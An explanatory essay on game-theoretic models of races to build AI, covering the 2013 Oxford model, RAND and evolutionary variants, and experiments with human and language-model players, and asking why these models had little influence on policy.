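# Why game-theoretic models of AI races had little influence on policy

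## What an AI race model is, and what influence on policy would look like

An AI race model is a mathematical model in which rivals, such as research teams, companies or countries, compete to build a powerful artificial intelligence first and can gain speed by spending less on safety. The best-known example appeared in 2013 as an eight-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford that studied large-scale risks to humanity. Economists, political scientists and game theorists have since built many variants. In most of them, rivals who would all prefer a safe outcome can push one another into an unsafe one.

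Over the same period, governments began to act on AI competition. Successive American administrations restricted exports of advanced technology to strategic rivals, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. According to a common account, the race models played almost no part in these policies, and researchers lost interest in the models after about 2020. Both claims need checking, which requires a basic understanding of how the models work and a definition of influence precise enough to apply.

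### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which one party cannot choose well without anticipating what another will do. The players may be people, firms or countries. Each player has two or more strategies, which are complete plans that cover whatever the others might do. Each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, a number that ranks the outcome by how much that player wants it. In the simplest games only the order of the numbers matters, so a payoff of 3 is better than a payoff of 1 but not necessarily three times as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the usual assumption that players can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and pick the action that serves them best given what the others do.

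Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at the AI company OpenAI, describe AI development as a game of this kind between two companies. Each can develop responsibly, which costs time and money, or skimp. They leave the payoffs as letters. With convenient numbers in their place, and company A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

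| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty, because haste puts it ahead. If B is hasty, A gets 0 by being careful, because it has paid for safety and still lost the race, and 1 by being hasty. So A does better by being hasty whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both companies are hasty and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

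The hasty pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. The careful pair is not, because either company could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting alone. "Equilibrium" here means only that the outcome is stable. Both companies would prefer the careful pair, but neither can bring it about alone.

A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. RAND, an American research organisation, recruited them and other academics after the Second World War to think scientifically about military strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection, which is the equilibrium. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report,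 pointed out that this was weak evidence of how people would play the game only once. AI companies also face each other repeatedly. They compete year after year, which gives them a chance to build trust and to retaliate, and Askell and colleagues accept that a one-off game probably makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are.

The game changes if customers who notice the difference leave the hasty company for its careful rival, lowering the payoff for being the only hasty one from 4 to 2. Care is then the best reply to care (3 against 2), and haste is still the best reply to haste (1 against 0), so both matching cells are Nash equilibria. This is a coordination game called the Stag Hunt, in which the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk,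 uses the same payoffs.

Askell and colleagues give a rule for when trust is enough. If A puts probability p on B being careful, A should be careful whenever

p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (hasty alone) + (1 − p) × (both hasty).

Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. In the coordination game, A should be careful if 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. In the original dilemma, A expects 3p from being careful and 3p + 1 from racing, so it does better by racing however much it trusts B.

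The two games lead to different policy advice. In a coordination game, reassurance alone can work, and companies may reach the better equilibrium by publishing what they are doing on safety. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this explains why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and wary customers have already made rushing less profitable for them.

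Which of the two games applies can depend on a single quantity. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), that quantity is the highest risk an unsafe developer faces of losing all its gains. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when that risk is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, safe and unsafe play are both equilibria, and above 92% only safe play is.

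### What a stylised model is for

A stylised model leaves out nearly everything to isolate one mechanism. It may give AI developers only two options, which nobody takes as a literal description. Its builders do not expect it to predict quantities, but it is sometimes less clear what they do expect.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report for policymakers, are more explicit than most about their aim of informing policy. In their model, two countries choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country gets there first and collects the larger prize. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying,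 both countries tend to hurry. When the risks weigh more, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues call this main result "intuitive". They say the model is useful because it gives people who disagree about AGI a common and neutral way to discuss it, separates the dangers that come from the technology from those that come from incentives, and identifies levers, meaning things a government can act on directly to change the race.

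Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves things out. Real cooperation comes in degrees. A company may skimp on safety unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement. The advantage of moving first, on which their argument depends, may be small or absent, since latecomers do better in many markets. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they say they do not believe, and they warn that describing companies this way can help make it true. This unusual worry implies that a race model that influenced officials or executives could do harm by persuading them that a race is under way.

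Game theorists disagree about what their subject describes. Some regard it as mathematics for modelling consistent choices, which no observation could refute. Others think it explains how people actually reason about one another. A purely mathematical model can show an official which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but it can't forecast whether the United States and China will race on AI.

### The 2013 Oxford model

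The Oxford model gives each team a range of safety levels instead of two options. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk, because no other team has built an AI.

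The payoffs need one more ingredient, which the three call enmity and write as e. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI so long as it works. At e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a catastrophe. (Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.)

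In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. If µ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, so dropping precautions gives little advantage. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all precautions overtakes any rival that keeps them all. A higher µ therefore represents a technology for which skill matters more, relative to risk-taking, in deciding the race.

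The report came out in October 2013. Shulman contributed to it as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

The model's results depend on what the teams know about capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues solve it under three assumptions. The simplest is that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is somewhat realistic, because AI researchers in 2013 knew what money and people they had but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

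With no information, every team faces the same decision, so we can look for an equilibrium in which all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. We then consider one team cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut helps only if the team would otherwise have fallen short of its best rival by less than ε. Its own capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, so the chance of that is ε/µ, however many rivals there are.
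- Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/µ.
- The cost falls in the cases where the team was going to win anyway, a share 1/n of the total. There the chance of disaster goes up by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Neither cutting nor adding safety pays when gain and cost balance, that is, when se/µ = 1/n. Hence

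s = µ/(en).

If the teams' safety level is above µ/(en), each team gains more than it loses from a small cut in precautions, so they all cut back until they reach that level. If it is below µ/(en), each team does better by adding precautions. Once µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

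If each team knows its own capability, x, but no other team's, the same kind of balancing gives s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones. The most capable team still wins because every team follows the same rule, so the danger comes from cases where even that team is weak.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the top two matter. If the gap between them is ∆ and the leader's safety level is s, the second team must choose a safety level just under s − ∆ to overtake. Winning that way would give it a reward of at most s − ∆, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). The two rewards are equal when s = ∆/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. The larger its lead, the more safely the leader can act and still win.

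The overall risk is the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. The last column below shows one case, with two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster | Formula holds for µ up to | Risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | en | 50% |
| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | en − e + 1 | 67% |
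| Everyone's capability | ∆/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | e | 67% |

The example is easy to check by hand. With no information, each team sets its safety at 1/(1 × 2), or one half. With private information, each team sets it at half its own capability. The better of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third. With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap between the two draws, which also averages one third. The formulas change past the limits in the fourth column. With private information, the risk becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ], which shrinks very fast as µ grows. With public information, it becomes 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ], which shrinks much more slowly.

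These figures imply a dilemma like the one in the two-button game. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on having AI firms share out any enormous profits, converts the risks into payoffs. Before anyone's capability is known, each team is equally likely to win, so with two teams and enmity 1, each team's expected payoff is half the expected safety. That is 0.25 with no information and about 0.17 with private or public information. If both teams took full precautions, each would expect 0.5.

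Armstrong and colleagues draw four conclusions and give practical advice on most of them. One is that risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The technology largely determines µ, so they think people can do little to change it beyond steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions does not help much.

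Reducing enmity is more promising because it always lowers the risk. They suggest doing this by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Where µ is low and the equilibrium is especially dangerous, they suggest that the teams agree to move away from it altogether.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams have private information and µ is fairly high. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. The paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

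Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing. Whether private or public information is safer depends on the other quantities. They are equally safe in the example above, private information is safer once µ passes 1, and public information can be safer when µ and enmity are both low. Private and public information differ because a risky outcome requires every team to be weak when information is private, but only requires the top two to be close when it is public. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a truth that does damage by being known. Later modellers have disputed it.

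They mention that the model could make the information fuzzy, let enmity differ between pairs of teams, or replace the jump to equilibrium with a process that unfolds over time, but they judge the simple version enough for useful insights. Others have found larger gaps. Abraham and colleagues credit the model with founding the field but object that it leaves out the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. The model also gives the race a single finish line, whereas Askell and colleagues think AI may turn out to be a perpetual contest to stay ahead.

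The report ends with the hope that the model and its variants "may be of use in planning and regulating the development of AIs".

### The modellers who followed

Several groups took up the subject. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how successful strategies spread through a population, built the game in *To regulate or not* (2019). Teams there play safe or unsafe over many rounds, share the market according to their speed, and earn nothing in a round if someone finds out that they were unsafe. Trager and co-authors modelled the price of compute (the chips and processing power that AI needs) and what rivals know about each other. Askell and colleagues at OpenAI and Abraham and colleagues at RAND wrote with companies and governments in mind. Economists drew on an older tradition, the patent-race models of 1979 to 1987, to which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026)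 traces its approach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to racing at full speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) still uses the Oxford model's safety scale, with two countries each picking a level between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a moratorium.

### What would count as influence

A model's influence on policy is hard to identify, but it can appear in three ways: officials cite the model, the model shapes a decision, or officials adopt its concepts.

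The citation test is whether an official document names a race model or the paper that contains it. The document could be a strategy, an impact assessment, a parliamentary report or the explanatory notes to a law, but it must come from a government, a legislature or a body that acts for one. A think-tank paper does not count, however many officials read it. Abraham and colleagues, for example, wrote for policymakers, but RAND began the work on its own initiative and paid for it from its own income and from gifts. Their report is therefore evidence that modellers want to reach governments, but not that governments want the models. Anyone can apply the test with a search, but it is the weakest of the three, because officials may cite a model in support of a decision they had already made, and they often leave out the reading that did change their minds.

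The decision test is much stricter. It requires that, because of a race model, a government did something it would otherwise have done differently or not at all. Agreement between the model and the policy is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues recommended joint projects and trust between nations. A government that later funds a joint research centre is doing what they advised, but governments had reasons to set up such centres long before anyone modelled an AI race. Passing the test requires a documented link between the model and the decision, such as a briefing, testimony, a memoir, or a number in a rule taken from a model.

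The concept test is whether officials have taken up the models' ideas, even without the mathematics. An obvious candidate is the idea that competing developers will cut safety even though all of them would rather not. This is the most generous test and the easiest to misjudge, because the ideas are older than the models. Abraham and colleagues trace the idea of an arms race that neither country can leave alone to Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling, who was writing about it in 1960. An official who warns of a race to the bottom may have got the idea from the Oxford model, from Schelling or from a newspaper. Even an idea that clearly came from the AI literature may not have come directly from the models. Askell and colleagues explain the Oxford argument in prose, and a reader could take it from them without ever seeing the model, along with their advice to correct false beliefs about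 AI, collaborate on research, open up development to oversight and reward high standards. A fair concept test therefore requires evidence that the idea came from the models, either a term that the modellers introduced or a person who carried the idea from the research into government.

If the models have had little influence by these tests, there are four possible explanations, though few authors argue outright for any of them. First, the models may depend on quantities that nobody can measure, most obviously enmity, so officials could never get a defensible number from them. Second, their conclusions may be either obvious to anyone who has thought about competition or so fragile that a different assumption reverses them. Third, officials may have wanted policy tools, such as an export licence or a threshold above which companies must report, and the models' equilibria did not provide them.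 Fourth, the researchers may have moved on to applied work, leaving nobody to bring the models into government.

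## The view that the models rested on numbers nobody could measure

An official who wants to use a model has to put numbers into it and defend them to ministers and to the companies that will bear the cost. According to this explanation, officials could not do that with the race models. The quantities that decide the results, such as enmity or the chance of a disaster, have no agreed method of measurement, and modest changes in them turn an alarming result into a harmless one. The modellers acknowledge the shortage of data in their papers, but the claim that officials passed the models over because of it is only an inference.

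### How far the 2013 result moves

The Oxford model's results depend heavily on µ, the range over which the teams' capabilities vary. If two teams have enmity 1 and neither knows anything about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of µ/2, and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/2. The table adds the results for teams that know their own capability or everyone's.

| µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
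|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, µ is how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins the race. When the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, three in four races end in disaster if µ is 0.5, and none do if µ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for every value of µ but did not say which value describes AI.

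Enmity matters just as much. With µ at 1 and no information, the model gives a risk of 50% if an adviser thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (enmity 1). The risk falls to 33% at enmity 0.75 and to zero if the adviser thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe (enmity 0.5).

### What could fix µ or enmity

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes µ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. To measure µ, someone would have to compare the spread of capability among developers with the speed a developer gives up by taking every precaution. Someone might be able to estimate the spread, perhaps from how many months separate one laboratory's results from another's. The lost speed is much harder to estimate, because full safety in this model means zero chance of disaster, and nobody can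 work out how much a set of precautions would slow a developer without knowing what the precautions are.

Nobody could learn these numbers by watching a race either. A team's safety level is the probability that its AI works, but the race happens only once, and a single outcome is very little evidence about a probability. Even if an auditor could establish that two teams with no information had each chosen a safety level of one half, the formula for that case, s = µ/(en), would allow µ and enmity (e) to both be 1, both 0.5, or both 0.2. The effect of a policy depends on which values are right. A treaty that lowered enmity by 0.25 would cut the risk from 50% to 33% if both quantities started at 1, and would remove it entirely if both started at 0.5.

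Enmity, meaning how bad one competitor thinks a rival's success would be, is a preference, so one could ask people about it. But the people whose answers matter are heads of government and company executives, and a government that wants money for its own AI programme has a reason to exaggerate. The answers would also depend on the rival and might change after an election.

This problem carries over to proposals built on the model. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits, which makes losing the race less bad for the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a pledge to the Oxford model and finds that it has the same effect as reducing enmity. The size of the reduction depends on another quantity, donation enmity, which measures how bad a firm thinks it is for the money to go to the chosen causes. If two teams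 with enmity 1, µ at 1 and public information pledge half the prize, and value the donation as highly as keeping the money, effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. If they think the donation is as bad as a disaster, the pledge changes neither number.

### A model with seven quantities

The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han of Teesside University and three co-authors, replaces enmity with quantities that sound more like business. Two developers compete to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, and seven numbers describe the race:

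| Quantity | Meaning | Usual value in the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain, s | Steps an unsafe developer takes for each step of a safe one | 1.5 |
| Safety cost, c | What a safe developer pays each round | 1 |
| Benefit, b | Income per round, which the two share according to speed | 4 |
| Prize, B | Reward for reaching the goal first | 10,000 |
| Rounds, W | Rounds a safe developer needs to reach the goal | 100 for a short race, 1,000,000 for a long one |
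| Disaster risk, r | Chance that a developer who is always unsafe loses everything | Varies |
| Chance of being found out, q | Chance per round that unsafe work comes to light and earns nothing | Varies |

A developer who is unsafe half the time runs half the disaster risk. The payoffs in a single round, for the developer named in the row, are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
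| **Safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

Two safe developers split the income and each pay for safety. If only one is unsafe, it takes the larger share, unless it is found out, in which case the safe rival gets everything. With the usual values and no chance of being found out, a developer earns 1 if both are safe, 0.6 if only its rival is unsafe, 2.4 if only it is unsafe, and 2 if both are unsafe. Unsafe work therefore pays more in any single round, whatever the rival does. If the chance of being found out is one half, the four payoffs become 1, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.5, so a developer facing an unsafe rival does better by staying safe.

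In the model, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy the paper calls conditionally safe.

In a short race the prize is so large, spread over so few rounds, that the ordinary income hardly matters. Two safe developers each earn B/(2W) per round from the prize. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn sB/(2W), but keep it only with probability 1 − r. So developers as a group do better by being safe when 1 > (1 − r)s, which means

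r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads by imitation is a separate matter, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. To compare the two strategies, the paper adds up what each earns against both kinds of rival. The safe strategy gets B/(2W) from the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe strategy gets sB/W and sB/(2W), both reduced by the risk of disaster. Safety therefore wins out only when

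r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed gain of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become safe without any regulation. Below 33%, they become unsafe, and are better off for it because the benefit of the extra speed outweighs the harm from disasters. The range between the thresholds is the paper's "dilemma zone", where developers drift into unsafe work although they would all be better off being safe. In the model, regulation to restrain developers is warranted only in this zone.

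The thresholds depend on how much speed developers gain by cutting corners. If doing so doubles their speed, the dilemma zone runs from a 50% to an 83% risk of disaster. At a 40% risk, a regulator should leave developers alone if it believes that cutting corners doubles their speed, but step in if it believes the gain is only 50%.

### How far off the goal is

In a long race, the prize is so distant that payoffs depend almost entirely on income per round. Safety is better for the group when r > 1 − (b − 2c)/[b(1 − q²)], a threshold of 50% with the usual values and no chance of being found out. The speed gain no longer affects this condition. Because an unsafe developer gains little from being first, the conditionally safe strategy spreads at any disaster risk above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers therefore become safe although they would earn more by taking risks, and the paper recommends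 encouraging risk-taking.

The same risk can thus call for opposite policies. Suppose it is 40%, nobody ever discovers unsafe work, and the other values are the usual ones. The paper's formulas then give three kinds of advice, depending on the length of the race:

- If the goal is fewer than 2,500 rounds away, developers become unsafe but would be better off safe, so the regulator should restrain them.
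- Between 2,500 and about 14,000 rounds, they become unsafe and are better off that way, so the regulator should do nothing.
- Beyond about 14,000 rounds, they become safe but would earn more by taking risks, so the regulator should encourage risk.

Doubling the prize doubles both boundaries, so a regulator would also have to know how the final prize compares with ordinary income. A round has no fixed length in months or years, so a regulator cannot convert 2,500 rounds into a date. According to the paper, experts' views on when AI will reach such goals differ widely between fields and regions, and AGI may require several races of different lengths, which would put a regulator in more than one of these positions at once.

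The advice to encourage risk also depends on the model's definition of social welfare as the developers' average earnings. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the unsafe developer, while in a supplementary version its rival also loses some or all of its earnings. Neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race, so an official who worries mainly about such harm would have no reason to take the advice.

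*To regulate or not* calls its model "directly useful for policy makers", but also concludes that they need to clarify the timescale and the risks before they can choose a suitable regulation. Someone who has to decide now would therefore need two numbers that nobody has. The paper explains the difficulty with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until many people use it. The modellers build a model because theory has to stand in for the missing data, but an official could equally see the missing data as a reason to distrust the result.

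Later versions added more quantities. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers give up some of their own speed to punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, or to reward safe ones by speeding them up. They find that punishment can secure safety in the dilemma zone but can also hold back innovation where the risk is low. Rewards avoid this problem in several of their scenarios. To choose between the two, a regulator would also need to know how much a sanction slows its target and how much it slows whoever imposes it.

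Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, changed who competes with whom. Placing developers on a grid, where each races only its neighbours, made almost no difference. Giving a few developers many connections and the rest only a few, as in many real business networks, made unsafe work much less common and reduced the need for regulation. The pattern of rivalry is therefore one more thing to measure. They tried many values for the speed gain, the disaster risk and the chance of being found out, but kept the prize at 10,000, the income at 4 and the safety cost at 1 throughout. They justified modelling by the lack of data, as the original paper did.

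### Whether a model needs exact numbers

The main reply is that a model can be useful without precise inputs, because a policy may need only the direction of an effect. In the Oxford model, reducing enmity lowers the risk whatever the teams know, so a government could favour building trust between rivals without measuring enmity. Similarly, the windfall clause costs a firm nothing unless enormous profits arrive, so if joining benefits a firm, it does so however unlikely the firm thinks those profits are. A model of the clause could therefore leave out the probability of transformative AI, one of the most disputed numbers in the field.

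Using a threshold also doesn't require exact values. In the short version of the evolutionary race, only two of the seven quantities matter, the speed gain and the disaster risk. At a speed gain of 1.5, the dilemma zone covers 44 percentage points of disaster risk with two developers and runs from 33% to 94% with five. An official who thought the race was short and the risk serious but not overwhelming could therefore be fairly confident that the race fell inside this zone. *To regulate or not* similarly argues that regulators need to know only whether the goal is near or far in time.

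The defence works well for the disaster risk in a short race but badly for the length of the race, because experts dispute whether powerful AI is near or far. Knowing the direction of an effect also does little to help a government choose among several options. If trust-building and stricter inspection both reduce danger, and both use up money or political goodwill, the government has to know roughly how much each would achieve.

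The lack of measurements cannot fully explain why the race models had little influence, since governments have used climate-economy models despite long disputes over their central numbers. At most, it made the race models easy to ignore.

### Putting people in the race

Some of the inputs concern how competitors behave, which researchers can study in a laboratory. Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned the evolutionary model into an online game and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main statistical analysis covers 338.

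Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half. The payoffs in each round were those the model gives when unsafe choices have no chance of being found out: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they chose differently. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

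Only winners risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds they had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe could each expect 59 points, nine from the rounds plus half the prize. Two who were always unsafe could each expect 68 before the setback risk, so mutual safety gave a higher expected score once the maximum risk passed about 13%.

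Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely under a maximum risk of 90% than under 60%, but participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups. The slight difference between the groups was well within chance. The researchers had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would be related to unsafe play, but they found no such relationship.

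After the first results, the researchers revised their model, which now implied clearer differences at lower risks, and added the 10% group to test this. Its members played unsafely 64% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups in a simple comparison of averages. That comparison treated the two players in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The groups also differed in nationality, with 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group coming from South Africa, against 24 of 105 in the 60% group. In a regression that accounted for pairing, nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

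These results differ greatly from the theory's predictions. In its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle risk and 2% at the highest, according to calculations in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with AI models as players. Humans played unsafely 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model closer to their data by assuming that players copy success only weakly and often change strategy at random.

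Analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that players were reacting to one another. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafely. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to play unsafely only in the most detailed analysis, and only after a round in which both players had been safe. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafely.

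An experiment like this can estimate how strongly people respond to a rival's last move, how random their choices are and whether they notice a change in risk. A modeller could use those estimates instead of assuming that everyone imitates success or plays an equilibrium. The experiment cannot estimate the speed gain, the prize or the disaster risk of real AI development, because the experimenters chose those numbers. Its players also do not resemble the people in an actual race. They played for a few pounds over about nine rounds, and a disaster harmed only the player who suffered it.

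If people really do behave much the same at a 60% risk as at a 90% risk, an official could predict a race without knowing the risk exactly. The official would still need to know it to decide whether to intervene, because the choice between restraining developers and leaving them alone depends on whether the risk is above or below certain thresholds.

### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. They took 60 sequences of play from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. The people were unsafe 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54%. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

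The human players and the models differed more than the averages show. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano's play fit one of just three patterns 95% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. People reacted far less sharply to risk, so researchers who replaced them with this model would conclude that the risk level matters a great deal.

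It is also unclear how well such players follow the game. The researchers tested how well a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff of a single round without error, but it correctly worked out how the state of the race would change only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In other trials with this model, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with code letters could alter its later choices, even though the game was the same. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

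Races with three to five players might have tested the prediction that more competitors widen the dilemma zone. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily. Pham and colleagues do not treat these results as a test of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

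The most telling result for calibration came when the researchers told the models what sort of executive they were playing, on a six-step scale from cautious to risk-seeking. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. Researchers choose the preferences they write into a model's instructions, just as anyone using the Oxford formula chooses the value for enmity. The model's behaviour is therefore no evidence of how strongly a real government or company holds those preferences.

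## The view that the conclusions were obvious or fragile

On this view, officials could learn little from the race models, even with better data, and so had no reason to use them. Some of the results, such as that hostile rivals take more risks, were already obvious to anyone who had thought about competition. The surprising results were fragile and reversed when another modeller changed an assumption. The evidence comes from the modellers, who call many of their own results intuitive and have overturned several of one another's. It is an inference that officials ever reasoned this way.

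### A result its modellers call intuitive

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call three of the Oxford model's four main results intuitive. Only their finding about information surprised them.

Abraham and colleagues use the same word for the main result of their RAND report, and their game is simple enough to check by hand. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from using the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

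Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 56 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. That is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, and it costs c. At c = 10 the gamble pays, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 20 the gamble loses 4 points, so a country that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too, and the game becomes a coordination game. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

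(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and in a coordination game when the inequality runs the other way.

The formula can be used to work out what would end the dilemma. With c at 10, an agreement to share the benefits of AGI would do so if it raised the loser's payoff from 20 to more than 50, as would anything that gave a careful country more than a 37.5% chance of being first. But the explanation is right about the RAND game in the sense that few officials need a model to know that countries race less when losing hurts less or when sprinting gains them less.

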